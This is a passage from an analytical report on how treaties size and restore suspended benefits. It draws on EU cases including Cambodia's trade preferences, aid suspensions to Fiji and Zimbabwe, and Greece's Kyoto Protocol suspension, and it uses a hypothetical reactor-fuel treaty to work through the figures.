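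The WTO's method gives no useful figure when a breach causes other countries no economic loss. Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party, in 2017. This was a serious attack on political rights, but European exporters lost no sales, so an equivalent cut would have been zero. The EU instead based its cut on how serious the breach was.

Cambodia had sold its goods to the EU without duties or quotas since 2001 under Everything But Arms, a scheme for the least developed countries. The EU grants these preferences through its own regulation and makes them conditional on respect for core human and labour rights. It can therefore withdraw them more freely than a benefit it has promised in a treaty, but it still has to decide how much to withdraw.

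The EU began the withdrawal procedure in February 2019. Over the next twelve months its officials made fact-finding visits and held technical and political meetings with the Cambodian government, according to World Footwear. On 12 November the EU sent Cambodia a preliminary report and gave it a month to respond. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department (2019) told traders that any withdrawal would follow only after a further six-month grace period. The European Commission adopted its decision on 12 February 2020, and the duties took effect on 12 August, eighteen months after the procedure began.

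The EU's cut to Cambodia's trade preferences covered all travel goods and sugar and some garments and footwear, worth about €1 billion a year. This was a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides to partially withdraw Cambodia's preferential access to the EU market* (2020). Just Style's *EU ends some trade benefits on Cambodia garments, footwear* reports that the EU took 45% of Cambodia's exports in 2018. The cut therefore affected about 9% of Cambodia's total exports.

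Cambodia could still sell the €1 billion of affected goods at the EU's standard tariffs, so it did not lose the full amount. If those tariffs averaged 10%, for illustration, and sales stayed the same, the duties would be €100 million. A treaty should therefore state whether a "20% cut" means 20% of the trade or 20% of the value of the preference.

The EU chose products partly by their place in Cambodia's development, whereas the IAEA had sorted Iran's projects by purpose in 2007. Simpler garments lost their preferences, while higher-value garments, certain types of footwear and all emerging industries kept them, according to a Commission statement quoted by Baker McKenzie (2020). This selection protected Cambodia's chances of moving into better-paid industries, but it put the duties on basic sewing and stitching, whose workers had no part in banning the opposition.

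Withdrawing the preference for sugar may also have confused the message. According to the European Commission's *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020), the November report had noted "tangible progress" in resolving land disputes in the sugar sector, yet all sugar lost its preference. The Commission still had serious concerns, so this may have been justified. But a government has less reason to make further progress when the cut falls on the sector where it has already made some.

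The political results were poor. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2020) urged Prime Minister Hun Sen to lift the ban on the opposition party and drop the charges against its leader, Kem Sokha. Instead, a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years for treason in March 2023, and that July Cambodia held an election without its main opposition party. The progress on land and labour came while the EU was only threatening a cut, so the threat may have helped where concessions were easy to make. The government could have lost power if it had allowed a real opposition, and duties on handbags probably could not outweigh that risk.

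The economic effect is harder to judge because the duties began during the COVID-19 pandemic, which also reduced clothing orders. Export totals for 2020 reflect both causes and can't be used to separate them.

The withdrawal still seems to be in force in 2026. Global Trade Alert's *EU* (2020), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives no end date, but it was last updated in April 2020. The EU said it would keep monitoring Cambodia and might restore the preferences if human rights improved, according to Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department (2020). Cambodia expects to leave the least developed group, and Kiripost's *EU Says Cambodia Can Apply for GSP+ Trade Benefits After LDC Graduation* quotes the EU's ambassador as saying that duty-free access will last until 2032. Cambodia could then apply for another set of preferences with conditions on governance, labour and the environment.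 That application may give the EU more influence than the 2020 cut did.

### A procedure for sizing a cut

A treaty can use the gravity of the breach to set the maximum cut, and the pressure needed for compliance to choose a figure below that maximum. Harm helps show how grave the breach is, and can be the main measure where the loss is easy to count. The parties can settle most of how the cut will be measured before any breach, in four steps.

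1. Value each benefit by what the recipient would lose without it. If a state buys fuel for 40 and could get the same fuel elsewhere for 45, stopping deliveries costs it 5.
2. Remove the protected uses. What remains is the most that the supplier can ever cut.
3. Set a ceiling for each grade of breach, as a share of what remains.
4. Fix a date on which to review both the values and the size of the cut.

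The first two steps might produce these figures for the reactor fuel treaty. Each value already accounts for what the state could buy elsewhere.

| Benefit | Yearly value to the state | Protected part | Open to cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 40 | 5, for a reactor that makes medical isotopes | 35 |
| Loans | 25 | None | 25 |
| Laboratory equipment | 20 | 10, for hospitals and reactor safety | 10 |
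| Training | 15 | 5, for safety courses | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The parties might then set ceilings of 5% for a minor breach, such as a late report, 50% for a serious one, such as deliberately hiding a building, and 100% for a grave one, such as diverting material to a weapon. Out of a total of 80, these ceilings come to 4, 40 and 80. The percentages are political choices that no formula can supply, but they are easier to agree on before anyone knows which state will be accused.

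When the state hides its building, the supplier may cut up to 40. It estimates that it needs to cut about 19, so it suspends the unprotected equipment and training, worth 20, and leaves fuel and loans in place. If the building were worth 40 a year to the state, the supplier would need to cut about 50. The ceiling would limit it to 40, and it would have to expect the breach to continue. The treaty could provide that a serious breach becomes a grave one if the state has not corrected it by the review date.

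The review also matters because the values change over time. A state that finds a second fuel supplier has less to lose from a fuel cut than it did a year earlier. WTO awards are not adjusted for such changes, since the parties may not seek a second arbitration. Antigua's award was still $21 million a year in 2016, although the arbitrators had based it on revenue up to 2006.

Reviews should also correct cuts that were too large. PACER Plus, a trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and Pacific island states, has a useful rule for this, set out in *Consultations and Dispute Settlement* from DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. The complaining state can begin to suspend benefits 30 days after giving notice, without waiting for arbitrators to approve the amount. If the other state challenges the amount, a panel normally reconvenes within 15 days and reports within another 30. If the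 panel finds the cut excessive, it sets a lower level, then reduces it further to account for the loss the excess has already caused.

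## When and how suspended benefits are restored

A cut puts pressure on a state only if the state expects to get its benefits back by complying. In the reactor fuel example, the partner gains 15 a year from hiding a building, and the supplier responds by withholding benefits worth 20 a year. If the partner keeps hiding the building, it is 5 a year worse off than if it had never hidden it. If it opens the building but the supplier keeps the cut in place, it is 20 a year worse off. Complying is therefore the better choice only if the partner thinks the chance of restoration is above 75% (15 ÷ 20).

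Slow restoration weakens the incentive too. If the supplier takes six months to resume deliveries, the partner gets back only 10 in the first year, less than the 15 it gave up. A government that expects to leave office within the year may decide not to return to compliance.

Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement requires measures to end once the reasons for them no longer exist, but the parties must decide when that has happened and whether partial reform justifies restoring part of the aid.

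### What the drafters have to choose

A treaty can restore suspended benefits all at once or in stages. If it restores them all at once, a state that has met nine conditions out of ten gets nothing, and may give up if it cannot meet the tenth. Restoring them in stages rewards partial progress and leaves the supplier with something to withhold if progress stops. However, a state may meet the easy conditions, collect the benefits attached to them and ignore the hard ones.

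The EU lifted its restrictions on aid to Guinea-Bissau in two stages after the country's 2014 elections. In July 2014 the Council stopped applying the measures but kept the decision behind them in force for another year (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2015/541*, 2015). Aid could resume immediately, and the EU could probably have reapplied the measures without opening a new case if the army had intervened again.

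Drafters also have to choose between fixed criteria and political judgement. After an earlier coup in Fiji, the Council of the European Union bound itself in its *Council Decision of 9 April 2001* (2001) to revoke its measures once the country had held free and fair elections and had a legitimate government. This is about as firm as a political criterion can be, but someone still has to judge whether an election was fair.

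Measures can expire on a set date, as they did for the Central African Republic, or continue until the supplier lifts them, so any delay by the supplier prolongs the cut. The Council of the European Union moved Madagascar from the first system to the second in December 2012, when it extended the measures until it decided that credible elections had taken place and constitutional order had returned. Zimbabwe got more favourable terms, since its measures would lapse on 1 November 2014 unless governance there seriously deteriorated, according to the European External Action Service's *Statement by the Spokesperson on the expiration of the appropriate measures* (2014).

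Finally, someone has to verify that the suspended state has complied. That state has good reason to distrust the supplier's verdict, because the supplier may want to keep its money or leverage. An independent body is more credible if it has the access and expertise to find out what has changed. The EU judged Fiji's progress itself, while independent experts checked Greece's under the Kyoto Protocol.

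### Fiji: a condition for each year's money

On 5 December 2006 Commodore Voreqe Bainimarama, the head of Fiji's armed forces, overthrew Prime Minister Laisenia Qarase. Qarase had won an election seven months earlier that EU observers judged credible. The European Commission's *Opening of consultations with Fiji under Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement* (2007) classed the coup as a case of special urgency, but the Commission still wanted formal consultations before cutting any benefits.

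The talks opened in Brussels on 18 April 2007. Fiji's interim government promised to hold elections within 24 months of 1 March 2007, uphold the 1997 constitution, respect the independence of judges and report on its progress every three months. As intermediate steps, it would publish an election timetable by 30 June and appoint a Supervisor of Elections by 30 September.

The Council adopted its measures on 1 October 2007 for 24 months, with a review at least every six months. Much of the money at stake was to help Fiji's sugar farmers and mills through the restructuring of their industry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of consultations* (2007) attached a separate condition to each year's share of this money.

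| Funds | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar money for 2007 | None, because the EU set the amount at zero | Fiji received nothing |
| Sugar money for 2008 | Credible and timely preparation of elections, including a census, new constituency boundaries and a Supervisor of Elections | Expired on 31 December 2009 |
| Sugar money for 2009 | A legitimate government in office | The EU cancelled it in May 2009 |
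| Sugar money for 2010 | Progress in using the 2009 money, and continued democratic progress | The EU cancelled most of it in spring 2010 |
| National programme under the tenth EDF, with a possible bonus of up to 25% | Upholding the constitution, independent courts, proper handling of human rights complaints, and efforts to stop security agencies making threats | Still conditional in September 2011 |
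| Humanitarian aid, support for civil society, regional projects | None | Continued |

The conditions grew more demanding each year, from preparing an election to having an elected government. Fiji's ministers could see what they would lose by missing a step. But the 2010 condition was flawed because it required progress in using the 2009 money, which Fiji could not make if it never received any. After the EU cancelled the 2009 share, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 2010 amending and extending Decision 2007/641/EC* (2010) dropped that requirement and made the 2010 money depend only on the democratic process.

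### Seven extensions

On 9 April 2009 Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled that the military-led government was illegal. The next day the president abrogated the constitution, removed all the judges and announced that elections would take place by September 2014, more than five years after the agreed deadline.

The Council extended the measures seven times. The first four extensions, from September 2009 to March 2011, lasted about six months each. The next two lasted a year, and the last, in 2013, ran for eighteen months to 31 March 2015. Longer extensions meant the EU had to vote less often, but gave Fiji fewer fixed dates on which it could hope to regain benefits.

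The criteria barely changed during the first five extensions, although circumstances in Fiji did. In its 2010 letter to Fiji's president, the Council of the European Union admitted that some measures were out of date but preferred exploring new consultations to updating them unilaterally. *Council Decision of 26 September 2011* (2011) still made the tenth EDF programme depend on upholding the constitution, two years after the president had abrogated it. A year later, the attached list of commitments still called for elections by early 2009. Fiji could not have met those conditions as written, so it had to guess which substitutes the EU would accept.

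The EU committed only €8 million of the €60 million in sugar funds for 2008–10, and Fiji permanently lost the other €52 million, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision Amending Council Decision 2007/641/EC* (2013).

The EU first eased its measures against Fiji in 2012. Fiji had lifted its emergency regulations that January and, in March, begun a process meant to lead to a new constitution and then elections. In response, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 September 2012* (2012) allowed talks on how Fiji would use money from the next fund, the eleventh EDF, but only an elected government could sign the programme. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision Amending Decision 2007/641/EC* (2012) called this "a first cautious response" and noted that the substance of the measures had not changed.

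The EU's caution was sensible. In December 2012 an independent commission finished a draft constitution after wide public consultation, and the police confiscated it. The government wrote its own draft, restricted the registration of political parties and cancelled the assembly that was to review the text. The EU had conceded only some planning talks, so it had little to withdraw.

Aid to the country had partly recovered by then, though it bypassed the government. In 2011 the EU resumed support for vulnerable people. By August 2013 it had committed €17 million of a new €49 million sugar allocation and planned to commit another €31 million by the end of the year, working through regional and non-governmental organisations. The suspension still put pressure on the government, mainly by keeping the money out of its control and harming its international standing.

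In 2013 the EU finally set out how the measures could end. The EU and Fiji would revise the 2007 commitments together. Once Fiji had held free and fair elections and met the revised commitments, a review mission would visit, and the EU could end the measures if both sides agreed on the mission's recommendations. The eighteen-month extension of the measures was long enough to cover the election due in September 2014.

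Fiji voted on 17 September 2014, and the EU welcomed the conduct of the election (Agence Europe, *Shift to full cooperation between EU and Fiji*, 2014). On 21 November, the Council of the European Union approved a letter telling Fiji's president that it would lift the measures and resume aid once the two sides had finished programming the new fund (*Outcome of the Council Meeting*, 2014). Bainimarama, now the elected prime minister, signed the programme in Suva on 16 June 2015. It was worth €28 million for 2014–2020 (European Union, *National Indicative Programme for the period 2014-2020*, 2015).

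The election took place in the last month of the period Fiji's president had announced in April 2009. The annual losses therefore don't seem to have brought it forward, although they may have made it harder to postpone again. The EU's influence is hard to isolate because Australia had also redirected its aid and the World Bank had held back new financing, according to Devex's *A decade after coup, (Western) aid is back in Fiji*.

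### Greece: restoration after an inspection

Greece lost a treaty benefit over a problem much more like the late inventory in the reactor fuel example. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, but let them trade allowances and buy credits from projects abroad. To do either, a country needed a reliable national system for estimating its emissions. Otherwise it could undercount them and sell allowances it should have kept.

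In December 2007 expert reviewers reported an unresolved problem with Greece's system. Greece had moved the work from a contractor to its environment ministry that year, then given part of it to another contractor. The reviewers could not tell exactly who was responsible for what or whether the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they had not been able to meet the new staff.

The case went to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, which rules on whether countries have met their obligations. The branch heard Greece on 4 and 5 March 2008, took advice from four experts and made a preliminary finding on 6 March. It confirmed that finding by eight votes to one in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), dated 17 April. Greece lost access to all three of the Protocol's market mechanisms and had three months to submit a plan to fix the problem.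 This was the first such ruling since the Protocol took effect in 2005, according to The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading*.

Greece had just submitted its latest annual inventory on time. The branch replied that submitting on time did not by itself prove that the system behind the inventory worked. It wanted reviewers to visit Greece and examine the new system together with an inventory the system had produced. Greece therefore knew from the day of its suspension what evidence it would need to regain its benefits.

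In their report, published on 17 October, the reviewers found that the new system was fully operational and that the staff could prepare inventories on time. The old contractor had handed over its data, and the ministry had set up its own archive and named deputies to cover staff turnover. The branch had sent back Greece's first plan, so on 27 October Greece submitted a revised one and asked for its eligibility to be restored. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) granted the request by consensus on 13 November, just under seven months after the suspension.

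Restoration was all or nothing for Greece, which did little harm because the repair took only months. Greece also had a much easier task than Fiji. It could reorganise its emissions office without risking power, while Fiji's interim government would have had to hold an election. The Greek procedure would probably not have led to an early election in Fiji, but it could have spared both sides several years of outdated conditions.

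### Accurate criteria and verifiable ones

The branch's refusal to accept a punctual report is an example of a wider problem in choosing criteria. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses this problem for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI systems. It covers when the parties should relax the cap, but does not deal with restoring benefits.

Finke calls a condition accurate if it captures whether the risks of advanced AI have really been addressed, even when companies or governments try to game the test. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it and rests on evidence they all trust. The two aims usually conflict. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because reaching a date doesn't show whether the risks have been addressed. Progress in safety research and in society's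 readiness for AI rates high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.

Anyone could have checked whether Fiji held an election by September 2014, but an election in which the government had kept its main rivals off the ballot would also have passed that test. Requiring the election to be "free and fair" is a more accurate test but much easier to dispute. In Greece's case, it was easy to verify the date on the inventory but not the competence of the staff. Expert reviewers helped because they could examine the staff's competence directly and had no stake in the result. A treaty that funds good inspectors can therefore use more accurate criteria.

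Finke ranks accuracy first, then national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Verifiability should probably rank higher for restoring benefits. A supplier that restores a training programme too early can stop it again, but states that relax a limit on dangerous AI too early may be unable to undo the harm. The suspended state also needs to be confident that the supplier will recognise its compliance. In the reactor fuel example, the partner needed to be more than 75% confident, and a vague criterion could easily leave it below that. Finke's order fits better when the benefit is itself dangerous, as with equipment that could help make a bomb.

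Finke also recommends that the parties start with a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. Leaving the conditions until later is reasonable when nobody yet knows what safe AI development requires. It would work badly for suspended benefits, because a state cannot start meeting conditions that nobody has written, as Togo found.

### How restoration goes wrong

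Suppliers can discourage compliance by adding new demands whenever the state meets the old ones. In Fiji the problem was almost the reverse, because the EU kept its original demands while the government changed its constitution and its timetable. In both situations the state cannot tell what would be enough to restore its benefits. A treaty could fix the criteria when benefits are suspended and allow changes only if the parties agree or an independent panel approves them. The panel would matter most when events have made a criterion impossible to meet.

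Another danger is that a state makes only token progress. Fiji's interim government lifted its emergency regulations on 31 May 2007, as it had promised in Brussels in April, and the European Commission acknowledged this in August when it proposed the measures. RNZ's *EU and USA criticise emergency regulations in Fiji* (2007) reported that the government brought the regulations back in early September and that the EU objected that this appeared to breach the commitment. The reform had lasted just over three months, so it would not have counted under a rule that a state must meet a condition for six months before getting credit for it. Keeping early rewards small also helps, because the supplier loses little if the progress turns out to be false.

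A state may also relapse after it has regained all its benefits. Bainimarama's coup in Fiji came three years after the EU lifted its measures over the country's previous coup, in November 2003, and the European Commission concluded in 2007 that it might need "a differently calibrated approach". One option is a probation period, as in Guinea-Bissau. If the state repeats the breach within a year or two, the supplier can return to the last step of the ladder without starting again from the first. Probation has to end on a fixed date, because a state that could lose its benefits at any moment has less reason to value getting them back. Greece's reviewers tried to prevent a relapse by checking, before restoration, that the system could keep working after the next change of staff.

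Losses are hardest to repair when the state needed the benefit at a particular time. Fiji's sugar output fell from 310,000 tonnes in 2006 to 136,000 in 2010, while the cancelled money was supposed to be helping the industry adjust. The European Union blamed high costs, unproductive mills and the land tenure system, so the missing aid may have contributed little to the fall. Still, a new programme in 2015 came too late for any farmer who had quit in 2009. The EU limited the damage by setting aside the €8 million for people who depended on sugar and managing it through its own office in Suva.

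Permanent losses give a government a reason to comply quickly, but money that has been cancelled can no longer serve as a reward. By mid-2010, Fiji could do nothing to recover its sugar funds for 2008–10. A supplier can keep some of the pressure and some of the reward by holding the most recent year's withheld benefits in reserve and cancelling anything older. If it withholds 20 a year, a state that complies after one year recovers all of it, and a state that complies after three years recovers 20 out of 60. The EU treated the 2008 sugar money similarly, since Fiji could still have earned it until the end of 2009. This works for grants and loans, which a supplier can pay late, but a place on a training course is worth little once the course is over.

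## What the record of European aid suspensions shows

Most governments that lost European aid under Article 96, including Fiji's, eventually regained it. Portela examined seven suspensions between 2000 and 2007 and found five clear successes, one partial success (Guinea) and one failure (Zimbabwe). That is a good record for any kind of economic pressure, but it depends heavily on how she defined success and which governments the EU chose to confront.

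### Seven suspensions

Portela counted a suspension as a success if the EU thought the government had made enough progress to resume aid.

| Country | Breach | Scope of cut | Duration | Outcome by 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Coup | Partial | 2003–2005 | Aid resumed |
| Ivory Coast | Flawed election | Partial | 2000–2002 | Aid resumed |
| Fiji | Coup | Partial | 2001–2003 | Aid resumed |
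| Haiti | Flawed elections | Almost total | 2001–2005 | Aid resumed |
| Togo | Flawed elections | Almost total | 1998–2006, or from 1993 | Aid resumed |
| Guinea | Flawed election | Partial | From 2005 | Aid partly resumed |
| Zimbabwe | Flawed election and harassment of the opposition | Partial | From 2002 | Aid still suspended |

Some of these durations differ from those in Portela's table. The table gives Haiti's suspension as one year, but her text and the Council's decisions date the resumption to October 2005, so the suspension lasted about four years and nine months. The table starts Guinea's suspension in 2003, the year of the disputed election, but the EU did not redirect Guinea's aid until April 2005. Togo's suspension lasted either eight or thirteen years, because accounts differ on whether the EU really resumed aid between 1994 and 1998.

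Both of the almost total cuts ended in resumption, as did three of the five partial ones, so the sample doesn't support the idea that partial cuts work better. It doesn't support the idea that larger cuts work better either, because if the scope of the cut made no difference, both of the almost total cuts would still be among the five successes 48% of the time (5/7 × 4/6).

The successful partial cuts lasted about two years each, far less than the suspensions of aid to Haiti or Togo. The EU may have cut more where the government was more stubborn, so this difference doesn't show that small cuts work faster. Even the largest cuts spared humanitarian aid, so the record includes no total suspension to compare with the others.

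### What the EU accepted as progress

A supplier can resume aid for reasons that have little to do with compliance. The EU resumed aid to Haiti in return for a promise to hold elections, four months before Haiti held them. Other donors had been urging the EU to lift the suspension, and Portela cites the view that the EU wanted to look like a "credible partner" to them. In Guinea, the EU restored some aid after the government made slight progress, such as allowing independent radio stations to operate. Portela doubts that an outside assessor would have considered this sufficient.

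By the same standard, even Zimbabwe would have started to look like a success in November 2014, when the EU's measures were due to lapse, even though Robert Mugabe, the president whose conduct had led to them, was still in office.

Some of the successes were also short-lived. Fighting broke out in Ivory Coast in 2002, the year full cooperation resumed, and the EU never paid out most of the money it had promised. Fiji had another coup in 2006. Portela concludes that consultations can resolve an immediate crisis but not the underlying weakness of a state's institutions.

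### Why governments complied

Portela's main explanation is dependence on the EU, which was an important donor or trading partner for almost all seven countries. A suspension stopped new infrastructure projects, which discouraged investors, and other donors often cut their aid at the same time. The government could then expect a weaker economy and angrier voters.

This explanation does not fit Fiji very well. In May 2000 an armed group took the prime minister and members of parliament hostage, saying it was protecting ethnic Fijians from political domination by Fijians of Indian descent. The EU withheld new aid in April 2001 but continued existing projects and did not restrict Fiji's access to the European sugar market. Laakso, Kivimäki and Seppänen (2007), in *Evaluation of Coordination and Coherence in the Application of Article 96*, put all foreign aid at 2.1% of Fiji's economy, and the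 European share of that aid at 16.2% when consultations began. On those figures, European aid was worth about 0.3% of the economy. Sugar exports mattered far more, but any pressure from trade came from the fear that the EU might restrict sugar access next.

Fiji held elections in 2001, and that November the EU began to restore aid. It held back full cooperation because the new government had kept the mainly Indian Labour Party out of the cabinet, although the constitution entitled Labour to seats. Labour, the party the EU was trying to help, made the final concession by saying it no longer wanted the seats on offer. The EU then gave way and lifted its last conditions in February 2004.

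Portela also gives weight to neighbouring countries, which can supply a suspended government with goods and political support. Togo had encouragement from other ACP states, while Zimbabwe's neighbours backed Mugabe. But her table records no particular attitude among neighbours in four of the seven cases, and three of those four were successes. A suspension can evidently succeed without neighbours' active support, though their opposition to it may well be harmful.

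The government's attitude probably mattered most, and Portela calls it the central determinant. Some officers seized power from unpopular rulers and intended to hold elections anyway. Portela puts the Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania in this group. The EU did not cut aid to the last two because they cooperated. Where the EU did suspend aid to such a government, the suspension may have helped keep the new rulers to their timetable, but it did not have to persuade them to hold elections.

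Finally, Portela credits the consultations. The EU suspended aid to Nigeria and Sudan in the 1990s without a consultation procedure, and those suspensions failed. This suggests that consultations help, but a government that is ready to compromise is also more likely to make good use of them. EU officials complained to her that some leaders who were very cooperative during consultations became reluctant to carry out reforms afterwards.

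### Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's voters rejected a draft constitution in 2000, and Mugabe's government responded by seizing land from white farmers. It also intimidated the opposition ahead of the 2002 presidential election. In March 2001 Mugabe agreed to a political dialogue with the EU, but the two sides spent weeks arguing over the agenda. In October the European Commission proposed formal consultations, while admitting it was "hardly realistic to expect an early reversal of present policies".

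The EU wanted to influence the election, so it had little time. Zimbabwe refused to accept observers from certain EU countries, and the head of the observer mission had to leave within about a week of his team's arrival. On 18 February 2002 the EU closed the consultations and suspended aid to the government. It kept health, food and humanitarian programmes but added an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes. Unlike the suspension of aid, these sanctions imposed new burdens, and Zimbabwe was the only one of the seven countries to face both kinds of measure.

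Laakso and colleagues describe how the pressure then weakened. The Southern African Development Community would not interfere in Zimbabwe's internal dispute. France invited Mugabe to a summit in Paris despite the travel ban. State media reported every sign of European disagreement, and the government blamed the sanctions for the country's economic decline. In 2003 the EU adopted benchmarks for lifting its measures, but by 2006 some members feared that softening them would damage its credibility.

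The talks were rushed, Zimbabwe's neighbours were opposed, the EU was divided and Mugabe stood to lose power if he complied. It is impossible to say which of these problems caused the failure. Slower cuts would have dealt with only the first.

### Which cases reached the sample

The EU was selective about where it suspended aid. Portela notes that it invoked Article 96 where it thought it had a reasonable chance of influencing the leaders responsible. Suppose twenty governments break their commitments and five of them already intend to hold elections. If the EU suspends aid to those five and to two of the others, it will record five successes out of seven even if the cuts have no effect.

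The study also leaves out governments that complied before any cut, such as those of Guinea-Bissau and Mauritania. If they complied because they feared losing aid, their compliance was the best result the threat of suspension produced, and leaving them out makes Article 96 look weaker than it was. Portela excluded Liberia because it was under UN sanctions at the same time.

Laakso and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the EU chose its cases. Their evaluation, managed by the Dutch foreign ministry, covered 55 ACP states over six years, or 330 country-years. For each country-year, they compared standard scores for democracy and political rights with the EU's decision on whether to open consultations. They then reviewed all ten consultations held by then and did fieldwork in four of the countries.

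Consultations were only weakly related to how badly a country was governed, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13 in absolute value across six indicators. They were more closely related to a recent decline in governance, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 on five of the six. The EU thus tended to tolerate long-standing repression but react to sudden change. Coups explain part of this result, because the evaluators gave any country that had a coup the lowest possible democracy score, and every clear-cut coup in the period led to consultations. Without the coup cases, only three cases remain and the link to decline is weaker.

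The evaluation shows a problem for studies of whether aid cuts work, though it does not test that question itself. Countries entered the sample just after a sharp fall in democracy, when some recovery was likely anyway. A military government that has just suspended the constitution can hardly become less democratic, and many such governments promise elections within a year or two.

Politics within the EU further limited which cases led to consultations. The Commission avoided proposing them unless it expected the member states to agree, and its development department saw little point in using the article where the prospects were poor. The European Parliament asked for consultations with Ethiopia after flawed elections there, but its request failed. After opening talks with Zimbabwe, the EU waited about twenty months before using the article again. All the later cases except Guinea involved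 cooperative governments.

The evaluators recommended that the EU not use Article 96 against an uncooperative government unless all EU members were committed to reflecting the measures in their own aid. This is sensible, since France had increased its aid to Guinea while the EU was reducing its own. But following the advice would raise the success rate without making the cuts more effective.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Laakso and colleagues cite Hadewych Hazelzet, who compared EU reactions to almost 500 cases of human rights violations between 1989 and 2000. She concluded that donors were most likely to withhold aid where doing so was least likely to influence the government. Her cases mostly predate Article 96, so both patterns may be real.

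The two 2007 studies also disagree about the results. Laakso and colleagues list relations as back to normal in six of the ten consultation cases, with measures still in force in Togo, Guinea, Zimbabwe and Mauritania. Portela counts five successes among her seven countries. She includes Togo because, by her account, the EU fully resumed its aid in 2006. Laakso and colleagues' list gives four successes among the same seven countries.

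### Larger studies

*Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti 2026, a reissue of a 2023 article) used a much larger sample of 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018. The EU imposed 89 of them. The paper counted an episode as a success if the target conceded at least part of what the sender wanted, and tested about 80 aid suspensions separately.

Wealth helped countries resist sanctions in general. In the basic tests, each extra $1,000 of income per person lowered the chance that sanctions would succeed by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Wealth did not help countries resist aid suspensions. The authors think this is because other countries will trade with a sanctioned state for profit, but few will give it money.

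The type of government seemed to matter too. After adjusting for income, single-party regimes were 34 percentage points less likely to concede after an aid suspension, and military regimes 31 points less likely. The result for military regimes would be discouraging, because the EU suspends aid mainly after coups. However, the effect disappeared under a different classification of regimes, so it is uncertain.

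The results also complicate the argument about dependence. In some of the tests, countries that received more aid were less likely to concede when it stopped. But the tests measured aid in dollars, not as a share of the recipient's economy, so a large country could receive a lot of aid while depending on it very little.

Malawi shows how much pressure a large, coordinated aid cut can put on a government that has no other donors. Its president, Hastings Banda, had ruled since independence in 1964. In 1992, after he cracked down on protesters, Britain and the United States stopped all aid except humanitarian aid, and the EU froze new projects. The currency lost 22% of its value and the economy shrank by more than 7%. Banda sought replacement aid from China and North Korea, without success. That October he announced a referendum on allowing other parties, and he lost power in an election in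 1994. The protests had begun before the cut, though, so he was also under pressure at home.

The EU had less success in Ethiopia, where it suspended aid to the government in 2021 over the war in Tigray. Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024), in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions*, report that Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed was unmoved. They point out that leaders can gain support at home by presenting a suspension as foreign interference. They add that a suspension, unlike a permanent withdrawal, may suggest that the donor will resume payments even if nothing changes.

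None of this shows whether cutting aid in steps is better than cutting it all at once. The main regressions by Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti treat every aid suspension alike, whether it stopped funding for one road or nearly all development aid. Cheeseman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether targeted or general suspensions work better. A 2018 article on the Devpolicy Blog found that aid suspensions can speed up concessions but that their effect disappears in the long term. If so, spreading the cuts over several years could use up the period in which they work best.

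### The coups since 2020

Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Guinea in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. The EU and African organisations withdrew different benefits in response, but their measures are easy to confuse because they often came within days of each other.

The EU stopped most of its training for Mali's armed forces in April 2022. Days after the July 2023 coup in Niger, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced in the statement *Niger* that the EU was suspending budget support and all security cooperation with immediate effect. France also suspended its development aid and budget support, according to the news report *France suspends development, budget aid to Niger following military coup*. The case for urgent action in Niger was clear, but the EU started with a large cut and so had less left to threaten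 later.

The African Union (AU) suspended all five countries from its activities, so they had no say in its meetings. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) imposed economic sanctions on the four in West Africa. The EU took its own measures separately but supported the ECOWAS sanctions on Niger, as Agence Europe's *EU supports ECOWAS sanctions and suspends all security cooperation with Niamey* reported.

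| Country | Measures by African organisations | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | AU and ECOWAS suspensions, ECOWAS economic sanctions | Elections postponed |
| Burkina Faso | AU and ECOWAS suspensions, ECOWAS economic sanctions | Elections postponed |
| Niger | AU suspension, ECOWAS economic sanctions | No return to elected government |
| Guinea | AU and ECOWAS suspensions, ECOWAS economic sanctions | Coup leader stood for election; AU rights restored |
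| Gabon | Suspensions by the AU and the Central African bloc | Coup leader stood for election; AU rights restored |

In *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, Soumahoro (2023) blames inconsistency for part of this poor record. The AU did not suspend Chad after soldiers took power, and hesitated over Niger. Some of Mali's neighbours increased their cooperation with its new rulers while ECOWAS was trying to isolate them. The economic sanctions also hurt ordinary people, many of whom then sided with the soldiers.

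Other partners replaced some of what these governments lost. Cheeseman and colleagues describe how coup leaders denounced France and sought closer ties with Russia, which has sent military personnel to Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Russia could replace European trainers more easily than European budget support. The three countries also left ECOWAS in January 2025, which removed most of the benefits the bloc could still have withheld.

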